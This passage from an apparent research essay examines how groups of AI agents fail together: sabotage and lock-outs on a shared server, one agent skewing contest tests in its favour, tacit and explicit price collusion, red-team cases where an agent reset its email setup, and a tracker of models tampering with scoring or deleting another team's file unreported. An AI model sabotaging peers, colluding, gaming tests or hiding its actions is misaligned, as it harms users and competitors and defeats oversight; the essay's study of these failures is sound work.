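Relaxing these assumptions could help or hurt. Agents that could talk might agree to wait, or might mislead each other. The last assumption, that either agent can act alone, matters most in practice because a deployer can often remove it. If the advertising system requires the manager's signature for every campaign, neither agent can launch one alone, whatever it believes.

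None of this directly covers agents with different principals. An earlier version of the paper comes closer. In its example, two countries' AI systems detect a cyberattack. Agrawal and colleagues give each country a payoff of 6 if both systems wait for human approval and 3 if both act at once. If only one acts, its country gets 4 and the other gets 2. Waiting is stable if each side expects the other to wait, but acting at once is also stable, because a system that expects the other to act gets 3 by acting and only 2 by waiting. The countries need a reason to trust each other, such as a hotline or a treaty, more than they need different systems. Agrawal and colleagues expect that having several principals will generally make matters worse, but they have not proved it.

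Other work suggests caution about both the good and the bad results. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) works out what an agent facing an adversary must believe about the game and about its overseer's rationality to keep asking for supervision. So a hostile agent does not always destroy corrigibility. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* finds that even a single agent that is learning what a person wants can become incorrigible after minor changes to the model, such as letting the game repeat or attaching a penalty to the person's feedback. If a single agent's corrigibility is this fragile, the result about groups is weaker evidence of what real agents will do. Even so, testing each member cannot establish that a group is corrigible.

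### Putting people in the agents' place

All these failures can happen to people too. Two employees who share a cluster will flood the queue for the same reasons as the agents. Two campaign managers may each launch a campaign without asking their boss, for fear that the boss will pick the other's idea. The theorem isn't specific to AI either, and its agents and principals could be lawyers and their clients. A lawyer who serves a client faithfully can draw an equally faithful opponent into a lawsuit that costs both clients more than a settlement.

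The mathematics therefore proves that aligning each agent with its user does not prevent every loss, which already follows from any two faithful agents in a situation like the queue. The proofs hold for anyone with preferences and choices, so they cannot show that the remaining loss is a new kind of problem. Critch's belief that AI coordination is different has to rest on facts about AI agents, such as how fast they act or whether they can recognise one another. In the formulas, these facts could change the size of the loss but would not add a new term.

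The theorem also does not help in choosing a remedy. Sourbut and colleagues define collective capability without regard to how the agents come to cooperate, and their examples include communication, norms and institutions. The cluster's operator could limit each company to 10 jobs an hour, the companies could sign a contract with penalties, or the developers could train their agents to show restraint. Each remedy would move *CC* from 0 to 1 and save the same 12 jobs, although the first two are ordinary governance and the third is alignment research in a broad sense. The choice depends on cost and on who has the authority to act. The limit is probably cheapest where there is an operator, and training may be the only option where there isn't.

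Sourbut and colleagues found alignment far easier to estimate than capability from limited observations. They needed to observe agents both alone and together to estimate how capable each one was and how well they worked as a group. This matters for testing because a developer can observe its own agent alone, but it needs a competitor's agent to learn how well the two cooperate.

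## Do groups of agents fail in the ways that people and firms do?

The proofs leave open whether AI agents fail in ways of their own, but experiments can help. Researchers have put pricing programs and language-model agents into simulated markets, queues and team projects to see what goes wrong. If groups of people also fail in one of these ways, society may already have a remedy it can adapt. A failure that disappears when developers build better models may need no special remedy for groups of agents.

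Many of the results come from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Its agents all ran on Claude models, usually copies of a single one. Most of the other experiments also used copies of one model, in artificial settings. The main limitation of this evidence is that it shows how one developer's agents treat each other but reveals much less about how they would treat another developer's agents.

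### Conflicting orders

Anthropic gave three copies of a model access to the same server and told each to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. At first, none had any information about the others. Anthropic had already seen similar behaviour among agents in real use.

Anthropic ran an experiment on groups of agents 120 times with each model, for four hours at a time. With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work, and in many runs one agent ended the conflict by locking the others out. Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. When agents made peace, they often apologised, removed their sabotage and asked a person to decide.

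People get into similar fights. Wikipedia limits how many times a day an editor may undo other people's changes to a page, because editors who disagree could otherwise undo each other's work indefinitely. Anthropic did not run the experiment with people, and three programmers in one office would probably have talked before they sabotaged anything. But the remedies are ordinary, such as having a manager withdraw two of the three orders or having the server let only one agent change the program at a time. These ordinary remedies and the high truce rate make the experiment some of the best evidence that such failures are familiar and that better models can reduce them.

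Mythos models often locked the other agents out before making peace with them, so things can go wrong even when the agents end in a truce. Anthropic warns that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly.

The terms of a truce matter too. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to hold a contest and keep whichever version of the program performed best. The agent writing in the programming language Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the losers gave up the task their users had set. A company that owned all three agents might welcome any settlement. But if the agents had worked for three competing companies, two of those companies would have had agents that abandoned their instructions after losing a contest a competitor's agent had skewed.

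### Facts that only one member knows

Suppose four people on a hiring panel have to choose between Nadia and Tom. All four know the same three good things about Tom. Each also knows one good thing about Nadia that nobody else knows. Together they have four reasons to hire Nadia and three to hire Tom, but each member starts with three for Tom and one for Nadia. Psychologists call this a *hidden profile*, and the panel can solve it only if each member shares what only they know and the others believe it.

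Anthropic gave groups of four agents problems of this kind about hiring, investment and buying property, with 400 trials per model. A single agent that had all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups built on Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of trials, and groups built on the other models in 17% to 36%. The weaker groups did worse than a coin toss because the facts that everyone shared pointed to the wrong answer.

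Research on people has found the same pattern. Group members mostly discuss what everyone already knows, and someone with a private fact either keeps quiet or gives way once the others agree. Anthropic did not give its problems to human groups, so it is unknown whether 85% is better than a committee would do. Still, the best model avoided most of this well-known human failure.

Huang, Jiang and Wang (2025), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, found related failures with models from OpenAI and Google. In one test, seven agents found a viral news story on well-known sites, and three traced it to a retracted paper. The agent that summarized their findings sided with the majority. In another test, an agent playing a senior doctor recommended a treatment that departed from the guidelines, and the other agents deferred to it in all ten runs. Huang and colleagues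 see these as failures familiar from human societies. Some human remedies would be easy to copy, such as collecting everyone's opinion before the discussion starts.

Agents can also trust too much. Anthropic had an agent choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. Anthropic points out that making agents more sceptical cannot solve both problems, because they would also dismiss a lone colleague who held the crucial fact. People deal with this partly through institutions such as courts, which discount testimony from someone with an interest in the case but protect a lone witness.

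In Anthropic's figures, Mythos 5 did best both at spotting liars and at using private facts. This partly contradicts the company's conclusion that good coordination does not arise naturally from greater intelligence or from aligning each agent. It suggests that developers can improve an agent's judgement of whom to trust without first building an institution to settle disputes between agents.

### High prices without an agreement

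The vending machine agents fixed prices by email, as people might. Software that keeps prices high without sending messages is harder for regulators to deal with. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, using simple programs that learned by trial and error which price to charge after seeing the previous round's prices. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could not communicate.

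Calvano and colleagues measured the result by how far profits rose from the competitive level towards the monopoly level:

Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

Here π is the average profit per firm, πᴺ is the profit if each firm sets its best price for a single round, and πᴹ is the profit if all the firms act as one monopoly. A score of 0 means competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. Two programs scored 0.85 on average, three scored 0.64 and four scored 0.56. If one program cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to the higher price. The prospect of losing future profits kept prices up. When Calvano and colleagues made the programs give much less weight to future profits, the score fell as low as 0.16.

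Human sellers can sustain high prices in the same way, although they may be worse at it. A review of early laboratory experiments, quoted by Calvano and colleagues, found that people often kept prices high with two sellers, rarely with three and almost never with four or more. In some later experiments, groups of three or four people did about as well as the programs.

In a typical setting, the programs needed 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take about eight years at one price every five minutes. Language models do not need this training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each agent was told to maximise long-run profit and could see both sellers' past prices but could not send messages. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level.

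The agents wrote down their plans after each round, and some plans mentioned avoiding a price war. To test whether these plans affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then raised its price by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Prices were also higher when the agents' instructions repeated that profit came first than when they mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. A shopkeeper could therefore raise prices unintentionally with a harmless-looking phrase.

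Better models have not removed this failure. When Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with GPT-5.2, the average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price (1.47) to the monopoly price (1.92). There was little reason to expect an improvement, since an agent that earns more for its seller is doing what the seller asked. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, a 2026 paper, agents kept prices high more steadily after an automatic process had tuned their instructions for profit, even in markets new to them. Much the same may be true of people. Fish and colleagues cite work by Han, Huffman and Liu, who found that managers with strong cognitive skills prefer to keep prices high, while those with weaker skills undercut competitors and earn less.

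Adding sellers does reduce collusion, as ordinary economics predicts. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), language-model agents raised prices by 22% with two sellers and 36% with three, but by only 11% with four and 3% with five. Anthropic tested groups of three to eight Claude agents. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they watched a public list and matched each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but equal prices are weak evidence for it, because sellers of identical goods also charge the same price when they compete hard.

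Experiments that combine people and software give mixed results:

- Normann and Sternberg (2022) found that prices rose when a simple algorithm replaced one of three human sellers, although the firm using it earned less than its competitors.
- Werner (2025) found that in markets with two firms, prices stayed the same or rose as more firms used algorithms.
- In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), prices were lower when people could hand pricing to an algorithm, or overrule its advice, than when they set prices themselves.
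- Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, found that learning algorithms tended to cooperate less than people in a repeated game in which each player gains by letting the other down.

Software is not always more collusive than people, but the rise in German petrol margins showed that the effect also occurs outside the laboratory. According to *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), prices did not change at German stations that had no local competitor. If margins had risen just because the software was better at judging what drivers would pay, those stations should have raised their prices too. The increase elsewhere probably came from competing stations' programs responding to each other.

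High prices are thus a familiar failure that better agents may make worse. They support the view that the harm arises in ordinary ways, but they also give reason to doubt that improving each agent will prevent it. Whether competition law can apply to sellers that never exchanged a message is a separate question.

### The same choice at the same moment

Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time and asked them to build a computer game together. Each could choose any name for its branch, a separate copy of the code to work on, and 18 chose "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop where Anthropic had suggested no subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked another group to make something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program. They could talk to one another but still ran into similar problems.

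A clash of names is easy to fix, but the same habit causes much more trouble when agents share a scarce resource. In another experiment, agents submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They were soon checking and resubmitting about 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted only 117 jobs.

People also rush for scarce things, such as concert tickets, often because they see others doing it. A depositor hears about a queue outside the bank and joins it, so a reassuring announcement may stop the run. But copies of one model can all make the same choice without seeing one another, because they reason the same way from the same instructions. Reassuring one copy about the others would therefore not necessarily help.

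These experiments had no human comparison group, so they do not measure how much more alike the agents were than people would have been. Thirty programmers who had attended the same course might also choose similar names, but it is hard to imagine 18 of them choosing the same three words in the same order. Anthropic expects agents in the same situation to behave much more alike than people would.

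The use of identical copies also affects this result more than the others. Agents in real use will have different instructions and histories, and many will run on other developers' models, so Anthropic expects them to vary more. Other experiments would have to measure how much a mix of developers helps. But many companies may well give similar tasks to copies of the same popular model, and the experiment with 30 copies is fairly realistic for them.

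As with the shared cluster, a limit set by the operator would have protected the queue. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents can agree on rules, but notes that its success would depend on the agents' instructions and the model's willingness to collaborate. Agents can also use communication to exclude others. In a test by Huang and colleagues, some agents worked together to take all the cheap computing time in four of six trials.

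Newer models have become better at dividing up work. When Anthropic had 80 agents build a game, those running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but few were accepted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on shared files without many of their changes conflicting. Anthropic compares the habit of working separately to the ways people fail to coordinate. It reports no similar progress on avoiding identical choices, and a developer has little reason to expect any, because every copy of a model that reliably finds the best answer will give the same answer.

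### A preference that one agent does not show

Testing agents one at a time can also miss a bias that appears only after they interact. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had agents play a game in pairs, each picking a name from a list without seeing its partner's choice. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered only its last five games, and its instructions did not mention a wider group. Groups of 24 agents still settled on a single name, usually within about 15 rounds.

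In one version, agents chose between only two names, Q and M. Agents with no memory of earlier games chose each about half the time, but groups tended to settle on M because of how agents reacted to failure. An agent built on Llama 3.1 that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Agents that succeeded almost always kept the same name, so the small imbalance grew until the whole group used M.

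Each agent had the bias from the start, but showed it only after certain experiences. A developer could have found it by giving a single agent an invented history, provided the developer guessed which histories to try. With two names, each game has four possible results, depending on what the agent and its partner picked, so there are 4⁵, or 1,024, possible histories of five games. With ten names, there are 100⁵, or 10 billion. The study therefore shows how easily tests of single agents can miss something that determines what the group does, though it does not prove that such tests must fail.

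People playing this kind of game also agree on shared names without a leader. Ashery and colleagues suspect that the group bias is unique to language models, but they call for more experiments with people to test this.

A determined minority of AI agents can also change an established name. In the tests, a few agents used the same alternative name in every game, whatever the others did. In a similar experiment with people, a minority of about 25% was enough to convert the rest. Among AI agents, the share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the names. Newer models were not reliably harder to sway. The oldest model needed 67%, while groups built on a newer one sometimes switched with no minority at all.

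Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, found that even for one model, the share of agents needed to change a group's convention depends heavily on the direction of the change. In groups built on a DeepSeek model, 3% of agents could replace one convention with another, but changing it back took more than 63%. A group that resists a direct challenge may also change its convention in stages, so one measurement is weak evidence of how stable a convention is.

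Human tipping points vary too. Flint and colleagues cite estimates for real social changes that range from 0.3% to 40%. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) describes experiments in which Andreoni and colleagues could use features they had measured beforehand to predict where a human group would tip. It also warns that language-model agents still behave inconsistently in simulated societies, so the exact percentages for AI agents deserve little weight.

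A clearer difference is how hard it is to assemble a minority. Suppose the shopping agents in the drinks market all refuse to buy from sellers that hide their delivery charges. If breaking this habit took a quarter of the group, someone facing 10,000 human shoppers would have to persuade 2,500 people. In a market of 10,000 agents, the same person might just start more agents. An operator could prevent this by verifying who was behind each agent, but nobody could verify that on the open internet.

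### A weaker agent

Project Deal, in which Claude agents traded belongings on behalf of Anthropic's staff, tested a different kind of failure. Anthropic ran four markets. People carried out the deals from one, and the other three were for comparison. In two of the four, the stronger model, Opus 4.5, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by the weaker Haiku 4.5 instead.

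Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku got $38 for the same bike from the same buyer. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively did not significantly change the price, so people could not easily make up for a weaker model with better instructions.

They also did not seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was fair to both sides, people gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Anthropic also asked participants to rank their results in the different markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. The participants were volunteers trading small things they could do without, and people might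 check the price more carefully when buying a house.

Clients of a mediocre lawyer or estate agent are often in the same position, because they never see the deal a better one might have got them. Project Deal had no human negotiators to compare with, but the failure doesn't seem specific to AI. Better models remove it only if everyone has one, because upgrading one side creates a gap between the two.

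In one respect the problem is easier to deal with than its human equivalent. Nobody can ask ten lawyers to negotiate the same contract from scratch and compare the results, but Anthropic did something very similar with agents. A consumer organisation could do the same and publish the prices each model got for the same goods, without needing access to the models' training or goals.

### Reputation and speed

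Anthropic argues that much of people's reliability in groups comes from norms, courts and the memory of how others behaved, but that agents enter a market with "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to". On this account, agents can fail even if they understand a situation as well as a person would, because they have less reason to act on that understanding.

Part of this comes from how the experiments were designed. The agents in the naming games were anonymous, and those on the shared server did not know at first that other agents were working there. People also behave worse towards strangers they will never meet again. A fairer test is whether agents respond to reputation and retaliation when these are present, and the pricing studies suggest that they do. In the study by Fish and colleagues, agents raised their prices when their plans mentioned the risk of a price war.

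Calvano and colleagues also gave their trained programs new partners. The profit score fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, because each program had learned to cooperate with a particular partner. It then rose again in less than a tenth of the time the original learning took. Cooperation depended on a shared history, much as it does between firms. If a threat of retaliation can hold prices up, a marketplace can probably use a similar threat to make agents keep their promises, as long as they cannot escape it by returning under another name.

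Speed also leaves people less time to intervene. An agent that sends 30 requests a second sends 108,000 in an hour, so a supervisor who checked hourly would find the queue already jammed. The price agreement in Anthropic's game took three rounds. Older software is just as fast, but exchanges can halt it automatically because their operators know in advance that a sudden fall in price is a warning sign. In the server experiment, however, the trouble began when an agent wrongly believed its colleagues were hostile. An automatic limit would have had to detect the resulting sabotage among thousands of legitimate commands.

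## Does a mix of developers make a population of agents safer?

Measurements suggest that using models from several developers makes a population of agents safer, but by far less than the number of developers implies. Copies of one model tend to make the same choice at the same moment, whereas models with different training should have different weaknesses and find it harder to collude secretly. Companies choose their suppliers separately, so competition between developers would provide some of this protection without any policy.

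### What independence is worth

Suppose the operator of the drinks marketplace has five agents check every new listing for fraud, and each misses 10% of the fraudulent ones. A fraud gets through only if all five miss it. If their mistakes are independent, that happens with 0.1⁵ of frauds, or 1 in 100,000. If all five always miss the same listings, 1 in 10 gets through. Testing each agent alone would not reveal this 10,000-fold difference, because every agent catches 90% of frauds in both cases.

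Variety can also limit an attack, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor want several competing models in use. This works as long as the models don't all share the flaw the attack exploits, even if they aren't fully independent.

### Why varied systems might not collude

The researcher Eric Drexler made the best-known argument that variety among AI systems prevents collusion. He asked whether people could safely get answers from very capable AI systems that they do not trust. He argued that whether such systems cooperate against their users depends on conditions that a designer can change. He was responding to a common view that they would inevitably cooperate, which would make it useless to have one check another.

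| Condition | Collusion is easier | Collusion is harder | The drinks market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many | Three sellers |
| Effect of one defector | Small | Ruins the plan | Can ruin the plan |
| Histories and aims | Similar | Different or opposed | Different developers, but each seller wants profit |
| Communication | Free | A few fixed channels | Free |
| Decisions | Repeated and visible | One-off and hard to observe | Repeated, with public prices |
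| Knowledge of the situation | Shared | Not shared | Mostly shared |

A designer who wants honest answers can meet most of the conditions in the "harder" column. The designer can have some systems propose answers and others look for faults in them, so that any one critic can expose a deception. The designer can also limit which systems exchange messages, and use fixed models that keep no memory of earlier rounds.

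The drinks market meets very few of the conditions in the table. Using three developers changes the sellers' histories, which are only part of one row, and the sellers still share an interest in high prices. Defectors do offer some protection, as when GPT-5.6 Sol undercut the $2.15 price it had proposed. But the sellers meet again every day and can see who cheated, so they can punish a defector.

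Drexler's critics argue that if 20 systems much smarter than people would all gain by cooperating, they will find a way to do it that nobody foresaw. Drexler calls this an assumption and says he only needs to show that some arrangements resist collusion. One commenter who found him convincing still thought that preventing collusion would take careful design and many systems, and that two highly capable systems left to play freely against each other would almost certainly collude. The pricing experiments fit this view, since agents kept prices high when there were two or three sellers but mostly competed when there were five.

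Drexler's argument therefore gives good reason to build panels of checkers inside an organisation or marketplace that controls the conditions, but little reason to expect honest competition from whatever mix of agents turns up on the open internet. A mix might still make one kind of collusion less likely, in which each copy of a model cooperates because it expects the other copies to reason as it does. The size of that effect depends on how differently the developers' models behave.

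### How alike the models are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to 25 leading models from many developers and collected 50 answers from each. They used software to convert each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared these lists to score similarity. Answers that mean nearly the same score close to 1. The average score between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Models from OpenAI and DeepSeek used some of the same phrases when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. Jiang and colleagues warn that a group of models may lack real diversity if their training overlaps.

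Those scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two good answers to the same request would normally be. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers expressing clearly different ideas already score about 0.7 if they respond to the same request. A score of 0.71 between two developers' models may therefore mean only that both responded to the same request. They still found some real convergence. When they asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. But people have used that metaphor since antiquity, so a group of human writers might have converged on it too.

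Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, compared human and model answers to 390 requests in 13 languages. The average similarity was 0.657 between answers from two different people, 0.750 between answers from two different models, and 0.857 between two answers from the same model. Using different models thus recovers about half of the variety lost by relying on one. All 23 models had openly published weights, and their answers were about four times as long as the human ones. Davey and colleagues ruled out length as the explanation for the higher similarity between answers from a single model, but did not report the same check for answers from different models.

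Safety depends on whether the models make the same mistakes, and the similarity of their open-ended answers is a poor guide to that. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer on ten sets of test questions, beyond what chance would explain. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, pairs whose open-ended answers were closest in meaning scored 0.141, and pairs whose answers were furthest apart scored 0.139.

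### Whether they make the same mistakes

Direct measurements of mistakes are less reassuring. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33%, but that baseline is a little too low, because even models that made errors independently would choose the more plausible wrong answers more often.

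A standard formula turns such overlap into a number of independent opinions. If *N* judges make errors of similar size, and the correlation between any two judges' errors is *ρ* (0 if unrelated, 1 if identical), their average is as reliable as the average of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With *ρ* = 0, ten judges count as ten. With *ρ* = 1, they count as one. With *ρ* = 0.5, ten count as 1.8, and even a million count as just under two.

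*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested six of the most capable models as judges of which of two answers was better. Errors were about as correlated between judges from different developers (0.42 on average) as between different versions of Google's Gemini (0.40). Across all pairs the average correlation was 0.44, so the six judges together provided only as much evidence as about 1.9 independent judges.

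Mixing models helped more in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which asked small models for rough estimates of quantities. The correlation was 0.91 between two estimates from the same model and 0.59 between estimates from different models. Thirty estimates from one model therefore count as 1.1 independent estimates. Thirty from different models count as 1.65, which is a real improvement but still far below 30.

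Different models' predictions about world events overlap even more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, so the three are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. It cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, which would make three people equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.5 independent forecasters. The human figures come from earlier research, whose questions may have been easier or harder, so the comparison is approximate.

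Suppose the five fraud checkers always give the same answer on 42% of frauds and judge the rest independently. The correlation between any two is then 0.42, and all five miss about 1 fraud in 24. This is better than the 1 in 10 that a single checker misses, but far worse than the 1 in 100,000 that five fully independent checkers would miss.

The exact figure depends on how shared mistakes cluster, and they cluster more than the usual statistics suggest. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) gave 480 mixed questions to 15 leading models, and all 15 got the same 16 (3.3%) wrong. If each model had got half the questions wrong independently, all 15 would have failed together on only 1 in 32,768. A common statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of AI models also predicted far fewer joint failures, and the gap remained when the test included only one AI model per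 developer. The paper compares this with the models banks used to price bundles of loans, which similarly underestimated how often many borrowers would default at once. In that respect, correlated failure among AI models is a familiar kind of systemic risk.

Some of the overlap may come from faulty tests, since a wrong answer key marks correct answers from every model as failures. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six laboratories on 41 questions. At first, 47% of the questions that at least one model failed were failed by a majority of the models. After a provisional review of the scoring, the figure fell to 14%. Failures were still correlated, but percentages like these are hard to rely on without knowing who checked the answers.

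### Which mixtures help

Mixing developers seems to help least with the most accurate models, which are the ones companies most want to use. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. Better models get the easy questions right, and they may all fail on the remaining hard ones for similar reasons. If this continues, each model will get better at checking work, but adding a second one as a backup will help less.

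*Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that strong and weak models erred much more independently. The errors of a leading model and a weaker open-weight one had a correlation of only 0.07. But the weaker models were also wrong more often, so adding them as judges did not always make the majority vote more accurate. Operators may therefore have to use less accurate models to get less correlated errors.

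A majority can also outvote the one model that is right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) asked 15 models the same legal questions. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For fraud, the operator could instead hold any listing that at least one checker flags. One correct checker would then be enough to stop a fraudulent listing, but the operator would also have to review a larger number of honest listings by hand.

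Tieman and Markou propose a way to choose models that might fail separately. They use a compression program, which shrinks two texts further if they share patterns, to measure how similar two models' writing is without interpreting its meaning. After adjusting for how often each character appears, they found that the least similar pairs had 48% less excess agreement on wrong answers than the most similar pairs. Even the least similar pairs agreed more than chance would explain, and nobody has yet shown that choosing models this way makes a real system safer. Still, an operator could run this check itself, without access to the models' training.

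The evidence is similar for software written by different models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites work by Nogueira and colleagues in which combining models made failures less correlated, but improved reliability by less than half as much as fully independent failures would have. The result depended mainly on which models they combined. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends measuring independence instead of inferring it from the developers' names, and measuring it again after every update.

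In hiring, shared judgements can add up to a harm that no single company can see. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have been rejected everywhere (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a model drawn at random from a set covering five developers, about 20% got no interview. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, and human recruiters would also agree about many of them. But an applicant whom the models underrate cannot avoid the mistake just by applying to a firm that uses another developer's model.

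Researchers disagree about whether more variety requires different training. Jiang and colleagues think developers should train models to preserve it, partly because users should not have to manage it themselves. Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording a request helps. When they asked models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. However, the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and asking for originality is more useful in poetry than in fraud detection. Deployers can probably get some of the variety they need by rewording requests, but there is no evidence that this removes shared blind spots.

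### When difference causes the failure

The dangers described so far come from agents being alike, but some tasks require them to behave alike. Hammond and colleagues list "homogeneity and correlated failures" as one source of harm and incompatible strategies as another.

Their driving experiment is an example of incompatible strategies. Agents trained on different national rules failed to make way for an emergency vehicle. Agents without that training nearly always succeeded because they already shared a habit, and it did not matter much which one.

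The result dates from early 2025 and used GPT-3.5, an old model even then. A current model would probably know both rules and might work out from the road signs which one applied. Both groups of agents also came from the same developer and differed only in their later fine-tuning. Two deployers could create the same mismatch using a single model. The experiment therefore shows that different conventions can cause failure, but not that models from different developers start out with different conventions. If their answers are as alike as the studies above suggest, they may often share conventions by default.

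This makes the overlap between developers useful when agents need to make the same choice, as drivers do when they meet an ambulance. The overlap is harmful when agents need to make different choices, such as what to name their copies of a program or when to submit a job to a crowded queue. A mix of developers would tend to hurt in the first kind of situation and help in the second.

An operator can partly separate the two by requiring every agent to follow one convention for offers, cancellations and right of way, as aviation now does for collision warnings, while leaving the agents free to differ in how they look for fraud. This is familiar engineering, and it doesn't change the models or their goals. It is less useful where nobody can impose the convention, or where nobody notices that two agents are following different ones until there is an accident.

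### Experiments with mixed groups

Researchers can learn what mixing does only by comparing mixed groups with uniform ones on the same task. Suppose groups of Claude agents break 10% of their agreements and groups of Kimi agents break 30%. If a half-and-half group breaks 20%, that matches the average of the two, so mixing has added no failures. If it breaks 35%, mixing is causing harm, perhaps because the agents misread one another. If it breaks 12%, one kind of agent may be restraining the other.

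*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, used models from two developers but did not test whether mixing them makes a population of agents safer. For two weeks in February 2026, 20 researchers tried to make six agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts, lasting memory and the power to run commands on their own virtual machines. Four ran on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and shared one chat server, and two ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and shared another. The two groups also had different owners, so any difference between them could have come from the model, the server or the owner.

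In one case, a researcher who did not own an agent called Ash asked it to keep a secret and later to delete the email containing the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it reset its local email setup, which she had approved twice, and lost access to its mail. That failure involved only one agent, but other cases involved several, including some in which unsafe practices spread from one agent to another. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, not how often they do, and people prompted most of what the agents did.

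The vending machine simulation put agents from three developers into direct competition, and they still agreed on a minimum price. This is good evidence that different training does not prevent collusion. But one mixed group cannot show whether the mixture made collusion more or less likely. Three copies of Sol might have held the price for longer, or never have proposed one. Anthropic's groups of Claude agents also fixed prices when they had a private channel, but they played a different game, so the two results are not directly comparable. AI Village also brings together models from several developers, but it is an open-ended exhibition with no matched groups from a single developer.

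The comparison would not be hard to run, since Andon Labs has already built a suitable market. Until someone runs it, claims that mixing developers makes agents safer or more dangerous rest mostly on tests of each model alone.

### How uneven the other agents may be

Those tests show very large differences. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that each model faces 25 scenarios, with five runs of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was using and finished without reporting it.

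OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. But the developer is only a rough guide to how often a model cheats, because Gray Swan recorded much lower rates for two other Google models, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The spread within Google is wider than the gap between many companies, so a rule requiring agents from several developers could easily replace a model with a worse one.

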